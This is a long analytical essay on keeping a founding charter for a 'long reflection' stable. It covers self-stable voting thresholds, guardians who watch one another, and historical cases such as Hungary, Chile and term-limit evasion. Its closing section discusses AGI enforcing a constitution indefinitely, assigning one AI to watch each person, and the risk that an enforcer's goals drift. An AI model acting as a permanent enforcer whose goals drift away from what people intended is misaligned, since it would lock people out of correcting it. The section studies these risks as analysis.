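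A like-minded assembly would keep the 67-vote rule if its members thought a wrongful launch twice as bad as a wrongful wait, and would abandon it if they stopped thinking so. If a generation grew up with safe, cheap spacecraft and came to weigh the two errors equally, all 100 members would prefer a threshold of 51, and the protection would disappear just as launching became attractive. This is how amendment should work if they are right about the danger, but self-stability does not protect the charter from a mistake that most members share.

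Founders can do better by using one threshold for ordinary decisions and another for changing that threshold. Barbera and Jackson prove that simple majority for ordinary business, with unanimity for changing it, is self-stable in every society. The group never unanimously agrees to raise or lower the threshold, because some member always wants one no higher than simple majority and some member always wants one no lower. The five voters could keep their three-vote rule by requiring only four votes to change it, since voters 1 to 3 would be one vote short.

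The two-thirds requirement that many constitutions use has no such guarantee. In a group of 16, suppose 11 members each have a 99% chance of favouring any change and the other five each have a 1% chance. If exactly six members favour a change, they are probably all from the 11, and each of the 11 is more likely than not to be one of them. The 11 would therefore like six votes to be enough, and because they make up more than two thirds of the group, they can vote to make it so. In the example charter, the 67-vote rule protects the ordinary 51-vote rule only while at least 34 members don't want to lower it and at least 34 don't want to raise it.

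The second threshold needs protection too. Barbera and Jackson let it govern its own changes, so their solution also relies on a rule that covers itself. This seems to work for the five voters. If they lowered the requirement for changing the voting rule from four votes to three, voters 1 to 3 would change the rule so that two votes could pass a proposal. Voter 4's chance of getting the result she wants would then fall from 71.7% to 60.5%. She would foresee this and vote against lowering the requirement, and the other three can't lower it without her.

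Whether a rule is self-stable depends on who the members are, and the members of a long reflection would keep changing. Five voters who each have a 1/2 chance of favouring a change have a self-stable majority rule. If two of them become as cautious as voters 4 and 5, no single rule is self-stable any more, even though the constitution is the same. Barbera and Jackson assume a fixed population, and they expect a self-stable constitution to last only while the society has some continuity in its views. A rule that can be changed only by unanimous vote stays self-stable however opinions change, but with ten billion members it would never be changed, even after some of them had found out what was wrong with it.

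### Conflicts that come back

In Barbera and Jackson's model, members don't know which side they will be on. The political scientist William Riker studied what happens once they do. Majority voting can cycle, with each version of a policy losing to another, and Riker asked why legislatures nevertheless look fairly stable. Part of the answer is that rules about committees, agendas and the order of votes stop the cycle at some point. But *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (1980) argues that members who keep losing under a set of rules will try to change them. Riker called institutions "congealed tastes". He thought that if people's tastes on policy never settle, their tastes on institutions won't either, although the instability takes longer to show.

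The four blocs of 25 members whose amendments to the membership rule went in circles are an example. Suppose the founders try to stop the cycle by fixing the order of votes, and four procedures are available, each leading to a different version of the rule. Anyone who prefers version D to version A will prefer the procedure that leads to D. So 75 members want to replace the procedure that leads to A, a different 75 want to replace the next one, and so on round the circle. The 67-vote rule for changing procedures fails for the same reason as the 67-vote rule for changing policies.

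This depends on members being able to tell which procedure leads to which version. That is much harder with a rule that decides thousands of unknown questions than with a rule that decides one. The founders can therefore delay the conflict by keeping the rules general and applying them to every subject. They probably can't delay it for 10,000 years, because members would have time to record who wins under each procedure, and an AI adviser could work it out much sooner.

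Fear of later changes can also hold rules in place. *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, describes an elite that rules an absolute monarchy. Both the elite and the middle class would prefer a constitutional monarchy, but that would give the middle class enough power to go on to full democracy, which the elite likes least. If the elite cares enough about the future, it keeps the absolute monarchy.

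Something similar could happen to the charter's membership rule. Suppose it excludes artificial minds, and 67% of the seats can amend it. Of the 100 members, 50 want full admission, with limited admission as their second choice. Another 25 want limited admission but would rather exclude artificial minds than admit them fully, and the last 25 want exclusion. Limited admission would add 60 seats, and 75 members prefer it to the present rule. But the assembly would then have 160 seats and an amendment threshold of 108, and the 50 supporters of full admission would have 110 votes once the newcomers joined them. The 25 members in the middle foresee this and vote against limited admission, which fails with 50 votes.

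The middle members' vote can depend heavily on how long the reflection lasts. Suppose that, compared with exclusion, they would gain 3 units a year from limited admission and lose 1 unit a year from full admission, which would follow five years later. They would gain 15 units in the first five years and lose them all over the next 15 years. They would vote for limited admission in a ten-year reflection but block it in one that lasted centuries.

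The founders could reassure members who fear further admissions by barring newcomers from voting on admissions. But the newcomers and their 50 allies would have the votes to repeal this guarantee and then admit everyone else, another two-step repeal. The guarantee works only if newcomers also cannot vote on changing it. With that addition, entrenching one rule lets members reform another, because they no longer fear what will follow.

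Fear of what a reform might lead to could also protect the ban on irreversible acts. Members who see nothing wrong with a small probe might still refuse to allow it if they expected the companies that built it to use their new wealth to campaign for a fleet. This protection depends on members looking ahead and forecasting well. Later generations may not share the founders' worries or have experienced the events that caused them, so they could pass a reform that looks harmless on its own.

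### Guardians who watch one another

All the rules so far assume that somebody carries them out. The economist Leonid Hurwicz examined this assumption in his 2007 Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* Hurwicz helped found mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that produce good results when people pursue their own interests. He observed that a designer lists the legal moves, but that people can also make illegal ones, such as taking bribes. To predict what will happen, the designer has to include both the illegal moves and the people who are supposed to punish them.

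Hurwicz thought the series of guards could end with people who enforce the rules because they think it right. If guards at some level act on principle, nobody has to guard them. Any large population has some people like this, but the series ends with them only if they hold the right offices, and a faction that controls appointments will look for candidates who won't enforce the rules against it.

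Another way out is to arrange the guardians in a circle, so that each one watches some of the others and none goes unwatched. The charter could let the court remove corrupt election officials, let those officials call a vote on removing a judge, and let an auditor whom neither appoints inspect the accounts of both.

Guardians who watch one another in a circle behave well if they have more to lose than to gain. Suppose an office is worth 2 a year to the person who holds it, and a faction offers her a bribe of 10. With 20 years left, she would lose 40 if someone exposed her, so she refuses as long as the chance of exposure is above 25%. With four years left, she would lose only 8, so the bribe is worth taking even if exposure is certain. A pension that guardians forfeit for misconduct would help when terms are of ordinary length.

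A reflection is supposed to end, which makes its guardians harder to protect from bribery. If their offices disappear after the final decision, every guardian will be near the end of her term when that decision comes, and bribes could then be enormous. The founders should therefore let the guardians' offices and pensions continue well beyond the decision.

The circle also needs guardians who don't fail together. Suppose each guardian has a 10% chance of being corrupt in any decade, independently of the others and of earlier decades. Three guardians would all be corrupt at once in one decade out of 1,000 on average, so the chance of this happening at least once in 10,000 years is 63%. With five guardians it is 1%. But suppose there is also a one-in-1,000 chance each decade that a single faction fills all the posts. The chance of this happening within 10,000 years is 63% however many guardians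 there are, so beyond three or four, separating their appointments, funding and sources of information helps more than adding guardians. AI guardians would have the same problem more severely if they were copies of one system.

### Citizens who resist together

The people whom the guardians govern can also protect the safeguards. Chatziathanasiou's argument that a respected text helps citizens resist a usurper together belongs to the same line of work as the political scientist Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). Weingast models a ruler who needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens and can seize wealth from one while leaving the other alone. If both groups resist, the ruler falls. If only one does, the ruler keeps the wealth and the resistance is wasted.

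Suppose a faction takes 6 from group B, and each group that resists loses 1. B cannot win without group A, but A has lost nothing, so it does better by staying out. The faction can therefore rob B safely, and it may do the same to A the following year. The groups do better if they agree to defend each other every time, because each then loses 1 per attempt instead of 6 whenever it is the target. A gains from this agreement if it expects to be the target in more than one of every six attempts.

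A group that never expects to be the target has no selfish reason to join an agreement to defend the others. Human members would have no such reason to defend artificial minds, which Buchanan and Tullock's veil of uncertainty also leaves unprotected. The agreement also weakens if the groups can see the last attempt coming, as they can with the final vote of a reflection. In the last round, group A has nothing more to fear, so it has no reason to help group B. B knows this, so it has less reason to help A in the round before.

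Citizens also have to agree on what counts as a breach. Suppose five groups must act together to stop a faction, and each independently has an 80% chance of recognising a breach. All five will recognise it only 33% of the time, compared with 95% if each has a 99% chance. People can disagree about what counts as an "irreversible act", which gives the faction time to carry out its plans. A ban on launching anything out of the solar system leaves much less room for doubt, as does a fixed date on which an office ends or a required number of votes that anyone can count.

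People who were not there when the founders drew the line must also come to share an understanding of where it is. Generations that have never seen a breach may regard the line as a formality, and members who join by the thousand in a single year may never have heard why it matters. Members who don't age would remember, but a faction of them could also stay in office long enough to redraw it. The charter could give citizens regular practice by requiring every elected majority to hand over the armed forces, the records and the power to run elections on a fixed date. People would then learn what a lawful handover looks like and could tell when one had failed to take place.

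## How entrenched rules have fared under pressure

Several assemblies have rewritten a country's basic rules within limits that other people fixed beforehand. They are the closest real cases to members working under a founders' charter, but the longest took only about two years, and no assembly has ever deliberated on behalf of the whole world.

### Assemblies under rules they did not choose

In February 1787, the Congress of the American Confederation called a convention for the sole purpose of revising the Articles of Confederation. Any change to the Articles needed the approval of Congress and every state legislature. Rhode Island had used this veto in 1782 to defeat a tax on imports that Congress needed to pay its debts, and New York later blocked a second version. If each of the thirteen states independently had a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, all thirteen would accept it only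 25% of the time, but at least nine would accept it 99% of the time.

The delegates met in Philadelphia from May to September and wrote a new constitution that included a new approval rule. Once conventions in nine states ratified it, it would take effect among those states. The Confederation had no president or court that could object. Congress could have withheld the text, but sent it to the states without endorsing it. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify in June 1788, and George Washington took office the following April, when North Carolina and Rhode Island had not yet joined the union. Rhode Island joined in May 1790, by 34 votes to 32, after the Senate had passed a bill to cut off its trade.

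Madison defended the change by calling it absurd to leave the fate of twelve states to the obstinacy of a thirteenth. In *The Social Foundations of Constitutional Innovation*, Blake, Cozza and Armstrong treat the change as "constitutional hardball", legal scholars' term for tactics that badly damage constitutional norms without breaking a specific rule. That label is generous, since the Articles plainly required unanimity. They also suggest that the public accepted the change partly because Washington, the most trusted person in the country, had presided over the convention. A faction that wanted to escape a charter could use the same method, and a trusted leader would help it win public acceptance too.

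In 1993 South Africa's white-minority government and the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, disagreed about who should write the new constitution. The ANC wanted an elected assembly, and the government feared that the ANC would dominate it. They compromised on an interim constitution with 34 principles that the final text had to satisfy, and required a new Constitutional Court to certify that it did. The principles required regular elections, independent courts, protected rights, powers for the provinces, and special majorities for later amendments. Negotiators added the last principle, on self-determination for cultural communities, shortly before the April 1994 election to draw in Afrikaner nationalists. After that, nobody could lawfully amend the principles, the certification requirement, or the section protecting both.

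The election gave the ANC 312 of the 490 seats in the Constitutional Assembly, 15 short of the two thirds it needed to adopt a text alone. In May 1996 the Assembly adopted a text by 421 votes to 2, with ten abstentions. In September the court refused to certify it. Among other things, the judges objected that the amendment procedure was too weak, that the text shielded a labour law from constitutional review, and that the provinces had substantially less power than before. The Assembly corrected the text in October, the court certified it in December, and it took effect in February 1997.

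An almost unanimous assembly yielded to a panel of judges. It probably helped that the judges' objections were easy to meet, and that the ANC needed the cooperation of officials and soldiers who had served the old government. A ruling against the ANC's main aims would have been a harder test. The principles also bound only one decision. Once the court had certified the text, nobody could use them to challenge it again, and later parliaments could amend it under its own rules. A charter could copy this by requiring a court to check the reflection's final decision against a short list of principles that then lapse.

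Chile's party leaders relied mainly on a voting threshold. After mass protests in 2019, they agreed to let voters decide whether to replace the constitution written under Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, and 78% voted to do so a year later. The amendment that set up the convention required two thirds of its 155 members to approve each article, and it barred the convention from changing that threshold. Five Supreme Court judges, chosen by lot, could hear complaints that the convention had broken its procedures, but only if a quarter of the members signed the complaint.

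A two-thirds rule forces left and right to compromise if each can block the other. In the May 2021 election for Chile's constitutional convention, the right won only 37 seats, fewer than the 52 it needed to block an article or the 39 it needed to bring a complaint. Some members wanted to drop the two-thirds rule. The convention kept it, but the other members could reach two-thirds without any votes from the right. In September 2022, 62% of voters rejected the draft constitution.

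The parties set tighter limits on a second attempt. They agreed on twelve principles, had 24 experts write a first draft, and appointed 14 lawyers to check that the text followed the principles. An elected council of 51 could then change the draft by a three-fifths vote. This time, right-wing parties won 34 seats, more than the 31 needed to change the draft. They rewrote much of it, and 56% of voters rejected the result in December 2023. The old constitution stayed in force, although in 2022 Congress had lowered the threshold for amending it to four sevenths of each chamber.

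Chile followed its rules in both attempts to replace its constitution, and each time one side could write the text without the other. A supermajority rule inside an assembly forces compromise only if the assembly is about as divided as the public. The safeguard that worked was a final vote by people outside the assembly, with a tolerable fallback if they voted no. The founders of a long reflection could require the same for its final decision. This would not help the reflection finish, since Chile still had its old constitution after four years of work.

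### A majority that needed nobody else

Hungary's parliament could amend the constitution by a two-thirds vote. In 1995 a coalition that held more than two thirds of the seats wanted to reassure the opposition that it would not impose a new constitution alone. It added a clause that required four fifths of the members to approve the rules for preparing a new constitution, but a two-thirds vote could still repeal the clause itself.

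In April 2010 Hungary's Fidesz party and its ally won 53% of the vote and 263 of the 386 seats, five more than two thirds and 46 fewer than four fifths. In July they deleted the four-fifths clause by a two-thirds vote, the first step of the two-step repeal that threatens the example charter. The following April they passed a new constitution by 262 votes to 44, while two opposition parties boycotted the process.

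The same majority changed how parliament chose constitutional judges, enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 members to 15, reduced the court's power over budget laws and wrote a new election law. The party had just escaped one supermajority rule, but it then protected its own choices by placing many subjects under laws that only a two-thirds majority could change. It won two thirds of the seats again in 2014, with 45% of the vote.

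Fidesz held power for 16 years. Abebe, Hickey and colleagues, in *Annual Review of Constitution-Building*, a survey of constitutional reform in 2025 from an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, report that the Tisza party won a similar majority in 2026 and quickly began to amend the Fidesz constitution. They do not think other countries should copy this pattern, in which each party amends the constitution alone. But Fidesz's defeat shows that a faction that controls the constitution, the court and the election law can still lose an election.

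How well a supermajority requirement protects the rules therefore depends on how the seats are filled. In Bangladesh, where an uprising had driven out the government in 2024, one party won more than two thirds of the seats in February 2026 with just under half the vote. Voters had also backed a package of constitutional reforms, with 68% in favour, but whether the reforms take effect now depends on that party. Benin has one of the highest thresholds in the world for amending its constitution. A proposal needs three quarters of the members to go forward and then four fifths, or a referendum, to pass. In 2017 the president's proposals fell three votes short at the first stage. Two years later, the authorities kept opposition parties off the ballot, and the new assembly amended the constitution unanimously. The founders of the example charter could guard against the first problem by allotting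 seats in proportion to votes. To guard against the second, they would have to protect the rules on who may stand for election as strongly as the ban on irreversible acts.

Poland's two-thirds rule stopped formal amendments. The political scientist George Tsebelis describes the case in *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, a chapter of his 2025 book on amendment rules. In 2020 the governing party failed to get the votes to extend the president's term by two years, but by then its side had filled 13 of the 15 seats on the court that interprets the constitution.

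### Presidents who stay

Presidential term limits are a good test of entrenchment because it is easy to tell when a term is over. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) studied every country that had such limits at any time after 2000. They found 234 cases, in 106 countries, in which a president's last permitted term ran out. They used news reports and scholarship to determine whether the president had tried to stay, counting draft amendments and court cases as attempts but not jokes or passing remarks.

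A study of presidential term limits found 60 attempts to evade them, of which 40 succeeded. Its summary gives the share of presidents who tried as about a third, but 60 out of 234 is about a quarter. None of the presidents simply ignored the constitution, as rulers sometimes had in earlier times. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (2011), by Tom Ginsburg, James Melton and Zachary Elkins, lists nine such cases between 1870 and 1993 and treats term limits as a form of precommitment.

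| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Have a court reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the president controls | 6 | 2 |
| Postpone the election | 3 | 3 |

Presidents who tried to get around term limits by constitutional amendment succeeded 25 times out of 40, and those who used other methods succeeded 15 times out of 20. All 16 presidents who tried to abolish the limit succeeded, while 11 of the 15 who asked for one more term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because powerful presidents abolish the limit and weaker ones ask for less, so they do not conclude that bold requests work better.

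High thresholds did little to stop powerful presidents from extending their rule. Rwanda required three quarters of both chambers and a majority in a referendum to change its presidential term limit. In 2015, parliament and nearly 99% of voters approved an amendment that allows President Paul Kagame to stay in office until 2034. In Tajikistan, a peace agreement after the civil war limited the president to a single seven-year term, due to end in 2006. A referendum in 2003 allowed him two more terms, and another in 2016 removed the limit. This is close to MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", since each extension gave the president more time to prepare the next.

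If a term limit had a 17% chance of failing each time a term ran out (40 out of 234), it would have about a 15% chance of surviving ten such occasions. But the risk varies widely between countries. Excluding the strongest democracies, about half of the presidents in the survey tried to stay in office.

### Courts that removed the limits

Many legal scholars hoped judges would enforce presidential term limits after Colombia's Constitutional Court stopped President Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010. Versteeg and colleagues found no other court that had done the same. Niger's court tried to stop its president and failed. In about 30% of the cases in which presidents succeeded in staying in office, courts helped them.

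Honduras had one of the strictest presidential term limits in the world. A president could serve one four-year term, the constitution declared that limit unamendable, and anyone who campaigned to change it could lose the right to hold office for ten years. The Supreme Court set the limit aside in 2015, arguing that it violated rights to free expression and political participation in treaties that Honduras had ratified before it adopted the constitution. Nicaragua's court reasoned in 2009 that a limit on presidents but not on legislators was unequal and would cause the president's "political death". Bolivia's court went further in 2017, a year after voters had narrowly refused to let President Evo Morales run again. It found that the constitution's drafters had never really wanted term limits and had accepted them only as a compromise.

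Judges can get around an unamendable clause by appealing to principles behind the text. India's judges reasoned in the same way when they used the basic-structure doctrine to protect the constitution from parliament. Founders cannot give a court the power to protect a constitution like this without also giving it the power to get around an entrenched clause. They can make misuse harder by controlling judicial appointments, as the Bolivian case suggests. Bolivia's voters elected the judges, but only from candidates approved by two thirds of the legislature, which Morales's party dominated.

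El Salvador had an unamendable constitutional limit on presidential terms, a constitutional court, and a rule that two successive legislatures must approve any amendment. In 2021 the party of President Nayib Bukele dismissed the constitutional judges, and their replacements ruled that he could run again. In January 2025 legislators changed the amendment rule so that one legislature could act alone, and in July they abolished term limits. Requiring an election between two votes gives protection only if members cannot remove the requirement, and the first party to control two legislatures in a row can remove it. The charter could make removal harder by requiring any change to the two-vote rule to pass in three successive assemblies.

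Belgium also skipped the election, for less alarming reasons. Amendments there normally need one vote, then an election, and then a second vote by two thirds. Tsebelis recounts that the parliament elected in 2010 exempted only itself from the election requirement so that it could pass a long-negotiated transfer of powers to the regions. It kept the two-thirds requirement. Even members acting in good faith find such rules inconvenient, and the exemption is now a precedent for later exemptions.

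Governments can also get around entrenched rules by exploiting vague wording. Chad's constitution requires a referendum on any amendment except a "technical revision", which it does not define. According to Abebe and colleagues, the government gave that label in 2025 to a package that lengthened presidential terms and ended the limit of two consecutive ones. The National Assembly passed it by 171 votes to none. The phrase "irreversible act" in the example charter could be exploited in the same way.

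### What stops a president

Most of the failed attempts met widespread popular resistance. Protesters set fire to the parliament buildings in Burkina Faso and Paraguay. In Senegal, the court accepted President Abdoulaye Wade's argument that his first term did not count because the constitution was new. But his opponents united behind one candidate in 2012, and Wade lost and conceded.

Versteeg and colleagues attribute this to the clear rule and the visible procedure. During an amendment campaign, opponents know what to resist and when. This agrees with Weingast's point that citizens can resist together only if they recognise the same breach. China's government routinely breaks the constitution's promise of free speech without amending it, but in 2018 it formally removed the term limit before President Xi Jinping reached it. Of the 2,964 legislators, 2,958 voted in favour. The clear rule made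 the leaders act openly, but this did not help opponents, who could not organise.

This suggests that in a long reflection, the right to organise protects the other rules more than a high amendment threshold does. But that right is vague, so a faction could weaken it gradually without any step looking like a breach.

### Rules that are too hard to change

High amendment thresholds can guard against capture, but they can also protect rules imposed by people who seized power. In 2013, a government installed by a coup imposed a constitution on Fiji by decree. Amendments had to win three quarters of parliament and then three quarters of all registered voters, so at any turnout below 75%, an amendment would fail even if everyone who voted supported it. The constitution also forbade any change to these thresholds.

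In March 2025 an elected government tried to lower the thresholds anyway and fell one vote short in parliament. It then asked the Supreme Court for an opinion. The judges considered the constitution valid because it was effective, it had lasted, people had accepted it, and elections had taken place under it. But they refused to recognise the clause that protected the amendment rule, and cut the thresholds to two thirds of parliament and a simple majority of the votes cast. Alexander Hudson, who describes the case in the *Annual Review*, calls the ruling audacious but sees no other legal way to reform.

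Suber's account of law as acceptance fits the Fijian case well, because the judges gave up a rule that its subjects had never freely accepted and kept the rest. The judges in Honduras also set aside an unamendable clause in the name of a deeper principle, but their ruling made it easier for one person to stay in office, whereas Fiji's made it easier for later majorities to change the constitution. A charter could let its judges read a clause narrowly when that reopens a question, but never when it keeps anyone in power longer.

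The Gambia's constitution also dates from military rule, and most amendments need three quarters of the National Assembly. Reformers have twice failed to replace it, most recently in July 2025, when 35 of 56 members voted in favour and 42 were needed. The vote would also have fallen short of two thirds. The first draft counted the sitting president's existing terms towards a new limit, which his supporters disliked. The second did not count them, which may have lost it other votes.

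A constitution can also freeze without a coup or a decree. Albert, who designed the "entrenchment simulator", argues in *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* (2022) that the United States constitution is now "constructively unamendable", meaning amendable in theory but not in practice. Of about 12,000 amendments proposed since the founding, 27 have succeeded. Fifteen passed in the first third of the constitution's life, seven in the second and five in the most recent.

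The formal rule explains only part of why the US constitution is now so hard to amend. About a century ago, Americans passed four amendments in less than ten years, and some members of Congress thought amendment had become too easy. Albert says amendments later became rare because of party division, the habit of seeking change through courts and presidents instead, and the growing number of states, the effect that Dixon and Holden analysed. He cites Dixon's estimate that a threshold of about 62% would be as demanding today as three quarters was with 13 states. He also cites evidence that Americans who revere the constitution are less willing to amend it. So the respect for a charter that Chatziathanasiou counts on to rally people against a usurper can also make its mistakes harder to correct.

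Founders cannot make people respect their rules by writing that respect into the text. The Fundamental Constitutions of Carolina, which the philosopher John Locke helped to draft in 1669, declared in the last of their 120 articles that they would remain the "sacred and unalterable" form of government forever. The colony's owners issued a revised version within a year and further versions later, and the colonists never fully accepted any of them.

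### How long constitutions last

Individual cases are easy to cherry-pick, so larger samples matter. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) covers the constitutions of nearly every independent state since 1789, more than 900 in all. It estimates how the risk of replacement depends on a constitution's age, its design and events around it. It puts a constitution's life expectancy at 19 years, the same period after which Jefferson thought constitutions should expire. Fewer than one in five lasts 50 years.

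Those figures imply that a constitution has a 3% to 4% chance of being replaced in a typical year. At that rate it would have about a 4% chance of lasting a century and practically none of lasting a millennium. For it to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be more than 400 times lower.

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutions last longer if they are easier to amend, if more groups take part in writing and upholding them, and if they are more detailed. They explain the first result by arguing that people who can adapt a constitution have less reason to discard it. The Articles of Confederation fit this explanation, since every attempt to amend them failed and they lasted only eight years before the constitution written in Philadelphia replaced them. But the result is a correlation. Countries with calm politics may both amend their constitutions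 and keep them, and statistical controls can account only for the kinds of calm that someone has measured.

The figures also need careful reading, because a replacement can be a coup, as in Fiji, or a peaceful improvement, as in South Africa, and a long life can reflect consent or rulers' firm hold on power. The useful lesson for a long reflection is that a charter nobody can amend is likely to end when someone breaks it, and whoever does may not have the best reasons.

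### Whether the threshold matters

Political scientists disagree about whether formal amendment rules affect how often constitutions are amended, which bears directly on the choice between 51, 67 and 76 votes. Ginsburg and Melton proposed in 2015 that each country has an "amendment culture", a shared attitude to whether changing the constitution is desirable, and measured it by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. Once they accounted for this, most measures of the formal difficulty of amendment no longer had a significant effect on how often countries amended.

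Their measure records behavior, not attitudes. Countries often carry their old amendment rule into a new constitution, so a low past rate may reflect the rule rather than the culture. A fixed culture also cannot explain why Americans passed four amendments in a decade and then almost stopped.

The older rankings of amendment difficulty don't settle the question either, because they disagree. Donald Lutz ranked the United States hardest among 32 countries, and Astrid Lorenz put Belgium first among 39, although Belgium has turned itself from a unitary state into a federation by amendment. Tsebelis thinks these measures were poor, and his own index adds up the share of votes needed in each body that must consent, adjusting for how far two chambers differ in party make-up. He finds that strict rules reliably go with few amendments, while loose rules go with many in some countries and few in others.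 On this view, a high threshold can prevent amendments, but a low threshold does not cause them.

Blake and colleagues try to explain the remaining variation. They argue that people who trust one another and take part in civic groups find it easier to agree on an amendment. They first tested this on 57 democracies, comparing surveys of trust in institutions and in other people with the number of years in which each country passed at least one amendment. Higher trust went with more frequent amendments on four of the six measures of trust in politics and all four measures of trust in other people. Stricter rules reduced the frequency of amendments in every version of the test. An earlier paper, *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates* (2023), also covered the constitutions of the American states and similarly concluded that trust and civic activity can offset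 a strict rule.

They then followed democracies over time, using 1,005 country-years of data ending in 2013 and experts' ratings of how active civic groups were. A rise of a tenth of the scale in that rating was associated with about 70% higher odds of an amendment in a given year (plausible range about 20% to 140%). In the same model, requiring two thirds of a single chamber instead of half lowers the odds by roughly a third (plausible range 10% to 50%). The model leaves about four fifths of the variation between years with and without an amendment unexplained.

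Trust has a drawback for anyone worried about capture. The same study includes a survey experiment on the Equal Rights Amendment, a ban on sex discrimination that Congress sent to the American states in 1972 with a deadline for ratification. The last states needed to reach the required three quarters ratified it decades after that deadline. More trusting respondents were readier to accept shortcuts that avoided starting the process again as legitimate. Respondents thought starting again was the most legitimate option, but support for the amendment could outweigh this preference. In 1962, French voters similarly approved President Charles de Gaulle's plan for direct presidential elections, although he had bypassed parliament, which the constitution's amendment article did not allow.

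Ireland changed a contested rule while trust in politicians was low. Before a referendum on its constitutional ban on abortion, the government asked 99 randomly chosen citizens to study the question. They heard doctors, lawyers and campaigners over five weekends, then recommended replacing the ban, and voters agreed in 2018 by about two to one. Blake and colleagues think voters took the recommendation seriously because it came from people like themselves. The panel made amendment easier, though an additional body would normally make it harder. The assembly in the example charter could use such panels to examine old rules, particularly the membership rule, and let their findings trigger a vote.

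### From countries to the world

The evidence covers too short a period to show how rules would fare in a very long reflection. The oldest national constitution in force is less than 250 years old, and a 10,000-year reflection would last more than 40 times as long. The evidence is much more relevant to a ten-year reflection. Hungary's parliamentary majority took three months to delete a protective clause and a year to replace the constitution, so a faction with enough seats could capture a short reflection well before it ended.

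People rarely trust distant strangers as much as their neighbours, so if Blake and colleagues are right, a world assembly would also amend its charter less often than a country with the same threshold. A 67-vote rule that suits a trusting country could then make a world charter almost impossible to amend. This is a guess, because no one has measured it in a world assembly.

Countries can also get help from outside. In Guyana, a private citizen went to court so that a former president could run again, and Versteeg and colleagues report that the attempt failed only because a regional court intervened. When the Gambian president Yahya Jammeh refused to accept his 2016 election defeat, other West African states sent troops, and he left. Hungarians in 2026 could compare their country with the rest of the European Union. Hungary, Senegal and The Gambia are grounds for hope about capture in a world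 of many states, but a world assembly captured by a faction would have no outside court, army or example, so recovery would be less likely than the national record suggests.

The founders could keep some of that protection if the charter set up several regional governments, each with its own courts, elections and records. People under a captured assembly could then see how their neighbours lived and get help from them. The regions would need enough force to resist the assembly together, but no region should have enough to launch a fleet alone. None of the national cases shows this balance, because every state in them that could stop a neighbour's president could also have started a war.

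## Whether enforcement by AI would settle the problem

Every safeguard in those national cases depended on judges, soldiers and officials who could change sides. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could enforce a charter without ageing or becoming disloyal, so the charter might last as long as its founders chose. The founders would still have to decide what the AGI should enforce and who could change its orders.

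### An AI-enforced constitution

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the case at length, and MacAskill summarizes it in four steps. Suppose one country, alliance or world government has become far stronger than everyone else and wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely.

1. It aligns an AGI with the constitution, so that the system understands the text and has enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the system the power to enforce the text. The AGI might run the government itself. Alternatively, every police and military robot might obey the constitution, stop people from building robots that don't, and consult the AGI about unclear cases.
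3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in several places, so that no local disaster can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original AGI to check the working systems, whose weights change as they learn.

MacAskill compares the fourth step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. But the two men might not give the same answer. In 1791, Hamilton thought the constitution allowed Congress to create a national bank, and Madison disagreed.

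A stored mind holds much more than a text does. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a new technology, because they wrote down too little of their views. A stored mind could answer such questions. Keeping it intact is the easy part, because computers can hold several copies of each digit and use the majority value. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of damage between checks, the chance that most of them are wrong is about three in a trillion.

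MacAskill thinks two rival countries could enforce a treaty if each could verify that all of the other's military and police systems were aligned with the treaty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also suggests neutral "treaty bots" that would enforce an agreement between two parties, but warns that the agreement could persist even if both came to regret it. A treaty founding a long reflection would therefore need an amendment procedure that the machines also obey.

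### Which causes of decay it would remove

AI enforcers would not die and be replaced by people with different ideas. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would have held power only four years longer without ageing, apparently because most lose power in some other way first.

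Rulers often lose power because soldiers or police join a coup or let one happen, which loyal machines would not do. An uprising by everyone else would also fail if the machines greatly outnumbered the population. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution could assign one AI to watch each person, though they doubt it would need to. They add that an institution could make revolution impossible and still let people change the system by voting.

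AI enforcement offers less protection against outside states and new inventions. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war, and a state with loyal AI enforcers could also lose to a stronger one. New technologies have also changed values. The printing press, for example, helped to spread Protestantism. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect these disturbances to stop only if the world unites under one power and either people run out of major inventions or one group gets so far ahead that no invention could help its rivals.

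The record of presidential term limits suggests that loyal enforcers would fail to prevent many captures. Versteeg and colleagues counted 40 successful evasions of term limits, 25 of which used a constitutional amendment. An enforcer loyal to the constitution would have had to accept those 25 if the president followed the amendment procedure. It could have stopped at most the other 15, which included postponed elections and reinterpretations by courts. If the charter's enforcer stopped 15 of every 40 captures, a yearly risk of 1% would fall to about 0.6%, and the chance of avoiding capture for a century would rise from 37% to 53%.

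### What might still drift

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about storing information and repelling attackers solid, but they are less sure that an AI system's goals would stay fixed. They know of no credible objection to total stability, though they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. Error correction ensures that a program runs correctly, but such a program can still change its goals. An enforcer has to learn about new weapons, industries and kinds of mind. If its goals are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, this learning might shift them. The concepts that define its goals might also change meaning.

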